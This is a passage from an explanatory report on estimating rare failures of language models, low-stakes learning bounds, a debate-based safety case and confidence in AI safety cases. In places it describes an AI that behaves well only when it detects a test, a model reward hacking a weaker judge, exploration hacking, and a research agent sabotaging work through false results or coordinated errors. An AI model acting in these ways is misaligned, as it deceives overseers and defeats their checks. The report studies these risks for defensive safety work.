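Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also start from a less safe version of the model, but they extrapolate instead of reweighting. They measure how often versions between the less safe model and the original give harmful replies, then extend the trend to the original. They tested this on requests that Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, had refused 100 times in a row. The method identified which of these requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts, and ordinary sampling needed up to 30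 times as many replies to do this equally well.

This test measured how well the method ranks requests, not whether its probabilities are accurate. The researchers observed the trend but did not derive it from theory, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

A developer with failure probabilities for 1,000 test prompts may want to know how bad the worst of a million prompts will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, answer this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate, for example, how high a once-in-a-century flood will be. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of curve. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel type. They convert each failure probability $p$ into a score and fit a straight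 line to the ten highest scores:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p), \qquad \ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and $a$ and $b$ are the fitted constants. Because the fit is a line, $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-5}$, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, so the forecast multiplies it by 5/6 for each further tenfold increase.

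| Number of prompts $n$ | Failure probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.00007 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.0003 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0013 | forecast |

The developer should therefore expect one prompt in a million to cause a failure in about 1 in 780 replies, even though the worst test prompts caused a failure in only about 1 in 100,000.

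Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, which had no safety training. The prompts asked about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts of misuse that used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000 were that accurate 86% of the time.

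On average, however, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fitted one bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders. If the 72% and the 1.7 come from the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

In most of these tests, a failure meant producing one particular sentence, because one run of the model is enough to compute that sentence's probability, but many other replies could contain the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues counted any reply with a substance-specific keyword, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. However, they sampled only 100 to 500 replies per prompt, so this result applies to much more common failures.

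The forecast assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and that the ten highest scores show the shape of the tail. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that always makes the model fail. There is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 test prompts contains it. If none does, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts is still 0.0003. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of those 100,000 prompts will contain the phrase and cause a failure.

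A better fit to the ten points wouldn't help, because they contain no information about the phrase. Extreme-value theory describes what happens as samples grow without limit, but doesn't give the sample size needed for the highest values to follow the curve. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to show the extreme tail.

Angell and colleagues also used their importance-sampling estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the split was random, so almost every request had rewordings in both parts. The test therefore doesn't show how well the predictions would work for requests about new subjects.

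### Estimates from a model's internal computation

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, wants to estimate failure rates without needing to observe a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) began this work by defining the problem of low-probability estimation. Given a model, a precise description of its inputs and a yes-or-no property of its outputs, the task is to estimate how often the property occurs when it is too rare to find by sampling. One motivation is to detect a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. If the description gave every possible real input some probability, however small, a good estimate could reveal such a model before anyone found the cue it responds to.

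Wu and Hilton's experiments were much simpler. They used language models with one, two or four layers and random text from eight sources, such as hexadecimal characters or Python code. Each method had to estimate how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular token, using only 65,536 runs. The researchers used about four billion runs per source and model to determine the true probabilities, which lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.

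Researchers have compared two approaches to estimating how likely a model is to output a rare token. One, importance sampling over inputs, searches for texts that trigger the token. The other splits each of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and recombines them in every possible way, which turns 65,536 real samples into about four billion artificial ones.

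Importance sampling gave better estimates in these experiments, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the output, which can be impossible even when the probability is easy to work out. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but treating the function as random gives a probability of $2^{-256}$ for that hash.

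Wu and Hilton scored the estimates after correcting them with the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would know these probabilities in practice. They found that, without the correction, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate probabilities, especially those of the rarest tokens.

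Their own method reaches the rare event in steps. For example, if each of nine steps has a one-in-ten chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a probability of $10^{-9}$, but each step is common enough to sample. The method samples activations instead of texts, so it has to assume a distribution for them. It was less biased than recombination, but some estimates were far too low where the real tail differed from the assumed one, most visibly for hexadecimal text. Recombination did better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates.

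The Alignment Research Center has turned to what it calls mechanistic estimators, which calculate a model's average behaviour from its structure instead of assuming that unseen outputs resemble the ones already seen. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the potential gain with a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of the catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about $10^{18}$.

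Only an understanding of the model can justify assuming that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate that assumes independence. Assuming independence without that understanding is as risky here as it is for separately written programs.

An estimator of this kind can also leave out evidence that sampling would use. Suppose it checks 100 of a million possible prompts and the model fails on all 100. Sampling would give a failure rate near 100%. A mechanistic estimator, given no structural reason to expect failures, would return 100 in a million, or 0.01%, because it counts only the observed failures. The Center conjectures that such a striking pattern always has an explanation and that, given the explanation, a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well as sampling on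 average.

So far, the best results are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from a bell-curve distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer changes the means, variances, correlations and more complex statistics of the activations. They used this method to estimate how often an output would exceed a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the typical error was below 30% at probabilities of around two in a million. Sampling with the same amount of computation is less accurate at such probabilities than guessing zero.

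The researchers also prove that their method needs less computation than sampling for sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth with one class of activation functions. In the proof, however, they average the error over random weights. When they used the method to train small networks, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees don't extend to partly trained networks.

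The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from 2026, describes how the work could eventually apply to powerful AI. Developers would watch training for new structure in the model, pass a description of it to an estimator, calculate the probability of a catastrophe, and train the model until that probability was acceptably low. They would have to watch training because results in cryptography suggest that a finished model could contain structure that no feasible analysis would find.

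Several parts of this plan don't exist yet. The Center has no general way to identify learned structure or describe it to an estimator, and according to the account, its researchers don't fully understand even one non-trivial example. The theory also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, but developers know real prompts only through examples. The Center has done little recent work on defining which outcomes should count as good or bad. It also hopes to detect outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned that idea into a precise conjecture.

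### Whether any method gives an upper bound

| Method | Assumption about unseen cases | When the estimate can be far too low |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The altered model gives every kind of harmful reply often enough | It rarely gives one that the original gives more often |
| Extreme-value forecasting | New prompts come from the same source and the tail continues as fitted | A new kind of failure begins beyond the test set |
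| Mechanistic estimation | The calculation includes all the structure that matters | Events treated as independent have a common cause |

None of the experiments produced an upper bound on a trained language model's failure rate, but failure-free testing does if its assumptions hold. After 1,000 tests the bound is a loose 0.3%, but it covers failures caused by the unusual phrase that misled the forecast, which appears in one prompt in 100,000.

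Importance sampling could give a stronger bound if a developer could prove that the altered model was at least 100 times as likely as the original to give each possible harmful reply. If 500 replies sampled from the altered model were all harmless, its failure rate on that prompt would be at most 0.6% and the original's at most 0.006%, with 95% statistical confidence. Ordinary sampling would need 50,000 harmless replies for the same bound. But sampling can't establish the condition, because the condition also covers harmful replies that neither model has given yet.

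A developer could add a margin to extreme-value forecasts to allow for sampling error in the fitted line. Jones and colleagues leave this for future work, and such a margin wouldn't account for kinds of failure missing from the data. Parulekar and Liu show that some methods tend to overestimate, which is safer than underestimating, but a particular estimate could still be too low.

Mechanistic estimators come closest to giving a bound when the networks are random. If the mean squared error over such networks is $\varepsilon^2$, at most 1% of them can have an error above $10\varepsilon$. Training selects a model's weights, so a trained model is not a random draw and could be among the exceptions.

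## When a low average error rate is enough

It is hard to show that a language model almost never fails, so a developer may instead look for uses where an occasional failure does little harm. In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a low-stakes setting as one where a small number of decisions cannot cause unacceptable harm before someone corrects the system. Only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters in such a setting, whereas a few bad decisions, or even one, can be ruinous in a high-stakes setting.

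A developer in a low-stakes setting doesn't have to foresee rare inputs. The system may handle a new kind of input badly for a while, but the developer can train it on those cases. In the 100,000-answer example, the 600 errors on the rare dialect cost $10 each, or $6,000 in total. If nothing worse can happen before retraining, that is roughly how much the developer loses by not foreseeing the dialect.

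### How much a learning system can lose

Christiano's bound uses three quantities: the maximum loss per decision $\rho$, the delay $k$ before the developer can train on a decision (counted in further decisions), and the total number of decisions $T$. Compared with an ideal system that always acts as its developers intend, the total shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}.$$

To derive it, let $V_t$ be the expected value of the outcome if the real system makes the first $t$ decisions and the ideal system makes all later ones. The total shortfall is then a sum of losses from single decisions, each of which is at most $\rho$:

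$$V_0 - V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_{t-1} - V_t)$$

Without learning, this sum could be as large as $\rho T$. The square root comes from the theory of online learning, which studies systems that learn while in use. Suppose a system adjusts its parameters after each decision by gradient descent, the standard training method, and the loss functions are convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). Its total shortfall is then at most

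$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $D$ the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, and $G$ the steepest slope of the loss. Small steps make learning slow, while large ones make the system overreact to each case. The best compromise gives $DG\sqrt{T}$.

The loss functions of neural networks aren't convex, so this proof doesn't cover language models. Christiano expected language models to behave similarly and in 2021 knew of no experiments that suggested otherwise.

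The bound also assumes that the training feedback is always right. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add a term for a system that still makes errors in a share $\varepsilon'$ of cases after training:

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T$$

The table shows both terms for $\rho$ = $10, $k$ = 100 and $\varepsilon'$ = 1%, ignoring constant factors.

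| Decisions | Loss while learning | Loss from remaining errors | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 million | $0.1 million | $1.10 |
| 100 million | $10 million | $10 million | $0.20 |
| 10 billion | $100 million | $1 billion | $0.11 |

The loss per decision falls towards 10 cents and stays there, because more training can't remove errors that the feedback rewards.

### The same error rate with and without repair

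Suppose two systems each make 10,000 decisions, with an independent 0.1% chance of error each time. One approves refunds, and each error costs $20. This system will make about ten errors and lose about $200. The other controls a chemical plant, and any error destroys it. The chance that the plant survives is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about one in 22,000.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) expresses this difference as a sum versus a product. Ordinary online learning adds up the payoffs from all decisions. If each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on one decision, the overall chance is their product.

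If a system learns at the usual rate, its total number of errors grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ decisions, so it makes about 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in a million. Its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, which is good for refunds but not for a plant that a single error can destroy. Avoiding catastrophe requires the total risk, not just the average, to approach zero.

Christiano's bound accounts for permanent damage, because $V_t$ includes all later consequences, but it is useless for a plant worth $1 billion. In that case $\rho$ is $1 billion, and even with $k = 1$ the bound after 10,000 decisions is $100 billion.

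Some guarantees ignore permanent damage because they compare a system's actions only with the alternatives in the situations it actually reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of a choice between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to permanent high reward ("Heaven") and the other to permanent low reward ("Hell"). Under such a guarantee, a system in Hell performs perfectly, because no other action available there would do better.

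### Testing the premises

The argument for accepting a low average error rate has four premises: losses are bounded, people or software notice errors, errors can be corrected before they cause harm, and errors do not combine.

A developer can bound losses by restricting what the system can do. If payment software refuses any refund above $50, that limit holds however badly the model behaves. But the bound on losses has to remain valid as the model changes, and Buhl and colleagues warn that retraining during deployment could make a system more capable and allow it to do more harm with the same permissions.

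Errors are harder to notice when the system knows more than its supervisor. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. With more of this feedback, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell, because the model learned to write wrong answers that the weaker model accepted.

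One proposed remedy is debate, in which a second AI system, or another copy of the same one, argues against each answer before the judge decides. In the experiment, this kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. The longer reliability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

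The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words because the critic otherwise wrote longer and longer texts and won almost every debate, whether or not the answer was right. Even with debate, a quarter of the answers were wrong at the peak, so the experiment shows a better training signal but not a low error rate. It also provides little evidence about subjects in which arguments are harder to check than in mathematics.

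When a judge is occasionally wrong, debaters who learn from its verdicts can make many more mistakes than it does. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who have to learn what convinces the judge. For any number $d$ greater than 1, they construct a problem that the best learner can master with $d$ mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives $j$ wrong verdicts, every learner makes at least on the order of $dj$ mistakes. With $d = 10$ and 100 wrong verdicts in 10,000 rounds, a judge with a 1% error rate could therefore produce a learner with an error rate of around 10%, ignoring constant factors. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner's long-run error rate can approach that of its feedback.

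These are worst cases, and real problems may be easier. Lechner and colleagues also found cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers but cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

Whether correction is faster than harm depends on how many decisions the system makes before it is corrected, not on how many hours pass. A system that makes one decision per second and is retrained daily has a delay $k$ of 86,400 decisions. With 1,000 copies running, $k$ is 86.4 million, and if each decision can lose $10, the copies could lose up to $864 million before the first correction. An error that disables retraining would make the delay unlimited.

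Finally, errors may be harmless one at a time but dangerous together. Suppose ten small flaws in a program combine into a security hole that costs $1 billion. After the first nine, the decision that introduces the tenth costs $1 billion, so $\rho$ is $1 billion even though a typical flaw costs nothing. A valid limit on $\rho$ must therefore hold after any sequence of earlier errors. Christiano made the related point that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes if people don't understand what each one does.

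A system's outputs can do harm even if none of them contains an error. *Unexploitable search*, a proposal from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of an AI adviser that suggests only sound experiments but consistently steers researchers away from something they have overlooked. The proposal uses a game to make the system choose at random among equally good outputs. If every harmful output has a harmless near-equivalent, at least half of the outputs should be harmless. A plan that requires ten harmful choices in a row would then succeed only about once in a thousand attempts, provided the choices are independent.

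One critic objected that the game could push a well-behaved system into giving harmful outputs half the time and suggested keeping outputs close to what a human would write. The proposal's defenders replied that, for such a system, most of the game would concern differences unrelated to safety. Nobody has proved that the game works for players with limited computing power.

### The debate-based safety case sketch

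Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketch what a full argument of this kind would need. They consider a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims.

1. Training has taught the agent to play a debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
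3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit $\varepsilon$ during deployment.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable outcomes with an error rate of $\varepsilon$.

The first claim means that neither debater could gain much by playing differently. It would fail if the agent deliberately avoided trying certain strategies so that training could not reinforce them, a problem known as exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting this but no reliable method.

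Obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find, are a problem for the second claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a form of debate that reduces this problem. One debater breaks the answer into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The method requires that small changes in these probabilities don't alter the conclusion. If the first debater has no argument that meets this requirement, the method can't settle the question. In the sketch, it then returns no answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

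The sketch would use a model to simulate human judgement, which also has to be free of large systematic errors. In the online discussion of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the writer Wei Dai worried that debates could lead judges into unfamiliar philosophical questions that people answer slowly and often wrongly. A commenter replied that the system could decline questions outside the range in which human judgement is reliable. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could define that range, and the commenter conceded that the restriction would limit what the AI could be used for.

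To support the third claim, the developers would put every action up for debate and retrain the agent every $k$ steps. The agent would work in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and return something like a research paper. The developers would use the paper only if it passed several further debates, and would then reset the data centre.

The sketch needs a setting that tolerates some errors because $\varepsilon$ is not zero and the agent may be able to choose where its errors fall. UK AISI explains in its research agenda that learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random, but that in the worst case a capable model controls them. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and argue that successful sabotage would take at least $Z$ bad actions in one run.

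Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1% and $Z$ is 30. The agent then makes ten errors per run on average. If they are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about one in four million. But if the limit on errors holds only on average over many runs, the agent could make 30 errors in every third run and none in the others. In general, an average error rate only guarantees that

$$P(\text{at least } Z \text{ errors in a run}) \le \frac{n\varepsilon}{Z},$$

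where $n$ is the number of actions per run. To bring this limit down to 1%, $Z$ would have to be 1,000. The developers therefore need either a much larger safety margin or evidence that retraining limits errors within each run. They also need the reset to work, since otherwise bad actions could accumulate from one run to the next.

Buhl and colleagues concluded in May 2025 that the argument was not strong with the techniques available at the time. The new form of debate, published a month later, partly fills one gap.

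### What the sketch proposes for high-stakes use

In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim is false by definition, and the third fails because retraining may come too late. Buhl and colleagues expect this for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope safer systems can first help with the research needed to control the dangerous ones.

One proposal is to have the agent suggest many candidate actions and to run debates on them before it carries any out. UK AISI similarly suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single answer decides what happens. As with voting among separately written programs, this helps far less if the answers tend to be wrong on the same inputs. An agent that recognises a good opportunity for sabotage could make all its answers wrong at once.

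Buhl and colleagues need methods for finding the situations in which a model would misbehave to support the first claim. They hope these methods could also make training resemble deployment more closely. They think it plausible that human judges miss serious errors less often than trivial ones, but offer no evidence for this.

### Whether to aim for worst-case guarantees

Christiano argued in 2018 that good average performance is not enough for powerful AI, because a system that fails only rarely, or only in new conditions, could still do irreversible damage very quickly. Christiano's goal was a system that might make mistakes but would never fail malignly, meaning it would never use its intelligence to do something actively harmful.

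Christiano considered three approaches: searching for inputs that cause catastrophic failures and training on them, proving that no such inputs exist, and examining the model's internal computation. He thought all three were difficult but none hopeless. Searching can miss rare failures. In his illustration, finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds, so a year of searching would find about two dozen failures, and a thousand times as much real use would reveal ten more.

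Critics doubt that any of these approaches can provide a guarantee. A proof requires a precise description of unacceptable behaviour, which nobody can write down in full. Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of a human supervisor instead, but a critic replied that checking would probably require vastly more calls to that model than training does. UK AISI also thinks full formal verification may be too hard. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that people assume the worst for several reasons and often confuse those reasons.

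The alternative is to limit what one error can do. This still requires a worst-case guarantee, but for the system's surroundings instead of the model. The data centre in the sketch has to contain the agent whatever it tries. A payment limit or a missing network connection is much simpler to check than a language model, so such limits seem the better basis for a safety argument where they are possible. They don't help when the harm comes from using the output, as when someone acts on false research, or when the system must be able to take irreversible actions to be useful. Christiano's two positions are compatible because the 2021 work treats low-stakes settings as a first problem and leaves catastrophes as a separate one.

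When actions are irreversible, a system can also ask for help. In Plaut and colleagues' model, it can ask a mentor what to do instead of trying an unfamiliar action. They prove that, in general, a system that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. But if an ordinary online learner could learn the mentor's behaviour, one method makes both the rate of asking and the total added risk approach zero.

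This result depends on advice carrying over between similar inputs. If $\mu(x, a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the system takes action $a$ on input $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action, the assumption is that

$$|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for some constant $L$. This is a form of smoothness, so for text the distance has to reflect meaning rather than wording.

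The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to systems that also have to earn a high reward, but learning can be extremely slow. The bound on the total shortfall grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in the average shortfall takes a million times as many decisions if $n$ is 2, and $10^{22}$ times as many if $n$ is 10.

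## What a safety case needs from a confidence score

A developer can test a system, limit what it can do and have people review some of its answers, but still has to show that these measures together make it safe. A safety case does this by breaking a top-level claim, such as "this system is safe enough for this use", into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a hypothetical example about cyberattacks. One claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take the system offline. It follows from three narrower claims about how fast staff can detect the attack, revise the safety case and shut the system down, but only with a side-claim that no time passes between these stages. The evidence for the shutdown claim is a successful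 test of the emergency procedure, which also needs a side-claim that the test was realistic.

Safety engineers call a doubt about any part of the argument a defeater. In the example, one defeater is evidence that staff wouldn't follow the emergency procedure under pressure. The test result would still be correct, but it would no longer support the claim. Calibration results can likewise be accurate without showing that the system is safe.

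### Confidence in an answer and confidence in the argument

The model's confidence is about a single answer, while the assessor's confidence is about the claim that the system is safe and depends on the tests, the data and the reasoning. Barrett and colleagues compare the assessor to someone judging a weather forecaster who predicts sun tomorrow. The forecaster's record shows that such forecasts are right 95% of the time, a figure that describes the forecasting method rather than tomorrow's weather.

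When a claim contains a probability, it is easy to confuse that probability with the assessor's confidence in the claim. "At most one answer in 1,000 is wrong" is a claim about the system, and an assessor might be 95% sure of it. The same test results support a stricter limit only with less confidence. For example, 3,000 failure-free tests support a limit of one failure in 650 with 99% statistical confidence, one in 1,000 with 95%, or one in 2,000 with 78%. The assessor's overall confidence is lower than these figures if the tests are open to doubt.

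### From calibrated scores to a safe system

A simple argument that a system is safe might be that its mean confidence is 99.5% on the answers it gives without review, and its scores are calibrated, so only 0.5% of those answers are wrong.

The expected harm shows what is missing. If $N_g$ is the number of unreviewed answers of kind $g$, $R_g$ their error rate and $h_g$ the average harm per error, then

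$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_g N_g\,R_g\,h_g.$$

Average calibration determines only the total number of errors, $\sum_g N_g R_g$, and only for inputs like those in the test. The argument needs five more premises to establish safety.

| Premise | Guarantee that supports it | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment resembles testing | Weighted conformal prediction, or a threshold that adjusts during use | A known change in the mix of inputs, or feedback on answers |
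| Errors do not gather on harmful inputs | Multicalibration, or a separate risk certificate for each harmful group | Groups that the system can recognise, with enough labelled cases in each |
| Nobody selects the inputs to cause errors | A robust guarantee | A threat model that includes the real attacks |
| Exposure times harm is tolerable | A risk certificate combined with a limit on the loss per error | A known maximum loss and number of uses |
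| The evidence is sound | No statistical guarantee | Checks of the labels, the sampling and the reasoning |

The soundness of the evidence has no guarantee of its own because all the other guarantees take the labels and the sample for granted.

A safety case needs a confidence score that lets few wrong answers past the review threshold on questions where an error could cause harm. Once a developer has certified the error rate of the unreviewed answers in each group of such questions, average calibration adds nothing to the argument. The score is used only to select which answers go out without review, and Shen proved that a strictly increasing recalibration leaves the possible selections unchanged. Calibration still helps the developer choose the threshold.

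### A medication assistant

Suppose an AI assistant answers patients' questions about medicines. It passes doubtful questions to a pharmacist and answers another million a year without review, each with 99.5% confidence. Exactly 0.5% of these answers are wrong, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. The million answers include 2,000 about drugs that can kill at the wrong dose.

The assistant makes 5,000 errors a year, so all 2,000 of its answers about dangerous drugs could be wrong without changing the average. The other 998,000 answers would then contain 3,000 errors, a rate of 0.3%. If the errors were spread evenly across all questions, only ten of them would be about dangerous drugs.

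A few labelled cases can rule out the worst of these possibilities, but certifying a low error rate takes many more. The figures in the table hold at 95% statistical confidence if all the labelled answers about dangerous drugs are correct.

| Labelled answers about dangerous drugs | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 278 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 20 |
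| 2,000 | 0.15% | 3 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 2 |

To certify a rate of one error in 1,000, the developer needs 2,995 error-free cases. Collecting that many real questions would take almost 18 months, and the assistant would have to stay unchanged throughout. Labelling a random sample of all the assistant's answers would be far slower, because the sample would need about 1.5 million answers to include 2,995 on dangerous drugs. Testers could write questions instead, but the developer would then have to show in the safety case that those questions resemble real ones.

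Even the certificate doesn't show whether the assistant is safe enough. If one in ten errors about dangerous drugs kills a patient, two such errors a year would cause an average of one death every five years. If the number of users grows tenfold, the same error rate would cause an average of two deaths a year.

### Changing what has to be shown

The developer could make the assistant refuse questions about dangerous drugs. This removes only 0.2% of its answers, and its accuracy on the refused questions no longer matters. But the developer now has to show that a filter recognises these questions. If the safety case makes no claim about the assistant's accuracy, the filter can miss at most one in 1,000 of them, and certifying that rate again takes 2,995 error-free cases.

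Combining two weaker claims could require much less data. Suppose the filter misses at most 1% of questions about dangerous drugs and the assistant gets at most 10% of such questions wrong. If these failures are independent, at most one such question in 1,000 gets past the filter and receives a wrong answer. Certifying both claims together at 95% statistical confidence requires 404 error-free cases, 368 for the filter and 36 for the assistant.

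Independence is doubtful, though, because a patient who misspells a drug's name or writes "my heart tablets" may confuse both the filter and the assistant. Without independence, the two certificates guarantee only the filter's 1% limit, which allows up to 20 errors a year.

Mandatory review by a pharmacist keeps the service available for these drugs. If each review costs $20, reviewing 2,000 answers a year costs $40,000. Having a pharmacist label 2,995 test answers costs about $60,000, and the developer might have to repeat the tests after each significant update. Review can therefore cost less than the testing needed to show that it is unnecessary.

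Even when a pharmacist reviews answers, the developer still has to show that the dangerous questions reach the pharmacist and that the pharmacist catches the errors. If the pharmacist answers each question without seeing the assistant's draft, the assistant's errors on those questions don't matter. If the pharmacist reviews the drafts instead, the safety case needs evidence of how often the pharmacist approves one that is confident but wrong.

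A developer could add an independent check, such as a simple program that compares every dose in the assistant's answers with a table of maximum safe doses and blocks anything higher. The program would check all million answers, so it wouldn't have to identify the dangerous questions first. The developer would then have to show that the table is right and that the program reads doses correctly. A table of a few hundred entries is small enough for people to check completely. With this check, the safety case could claim only that no answer recommends an overdose. The program would not catch wrong advice about combining two drugs or stopping one suddenly.

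### How small doubts add up

Each of these arguments has several parts that could be wrong. Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, addresses this in three stages. The developer builds an argument whose steps follow logically, searches for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and tries to resolve them, then judges whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a published template for arguing that an AI system cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

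Assurance 2.0 also offers two ways to calculate the assessor's confidence in a claim $C$ that holds if all parts of its argument are true. With $d_i$ as the probability that part $i$ is false, they are

$$P(C) \ge 1 - \sum_i d_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(C) = \prod_i (1 - d_i).$$

The sum gives a lower limit, and the product requires the doubts to be independent. (Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both, but the lower limit holds without it.)

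For the seven-day claim in the cyberattack example, the researchers assumed that the evidence made the three narrower claims 60%, 90% and 80% likely. After they included the side-claims, multiplying the probabilities gave an overall confidence of 20%, and adding up the doubts left a confidence of zero. To reach 95% by either method, the assessor would have to be about 99.3% sure of each of the seven parts. The researchers expect this to be extremely difficult, and the seven parts are only a fragment of a full safety case. With 70 parts, the assessor would have to be 99.93% sure of each.

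An assessor who is 95% sure of each of the five premises behind the calibration argument may be only 75% sure that all five are true, or 77% if the doubts are independent. Conservative Bayesian inference shows that doubts of this size can easily outweigh the error rate that the argument is about.

Several separate arguments for the same claim could raise confidence in it. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, and either one is enough to support the claim, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%. As with backup systems, this gain disappears if both arguments depend on the same mistaken assumption.

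Assurance 2.0 also considers how much each piece of evidence contributes. If $E_1$ is the evidence so far and $E_2$ a new result, confidence in the claim rises by the factor

$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}.$$

A new result helps most if it is likely when the claim is true and unlikely when it is false. Suppose that after one good calibration test, an assessor is 50% sure that the medication assistant rarely makes mistakes about dangerous drugs. A second random sample will almost certainly look well calibrated whether or not this is true, so it would barely change the assessor's confidence. The assistant might have a 90% chance of passing a test on dangerous drugs alone if the claim is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. A pass would then raise the assessor's confidence to 90%.

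### Disputes over numerical confidence

Many safety engineers distrust numerical measures of confidence. According to Barrett and colleagues, a review by Graydon and Holloway found that some methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments gave implausible results. It also found that proponents usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or on historical cases. In a separate interview study of 19 practitioners, 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

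Bloomfield and Rushby believe that Graydon and Holloway's criticism doesn't apply to Assurance 2.0, because the method calculates probabilities cautiously and only after assessors have accepted the argument as sound. But they concede that the absolute numbers mean little, and recommend using them only to compare versions of an argument or to decide where more work would help most.

Barrett and colleagues propose using language models to simulate an expert panel, so that the estimates are reproducible. The original problem remains, because the safety case then depends on how well calibrated those models are. Their calibration would be hard to measure for rare or future events, since few outcomes exist to compare with the estimates.

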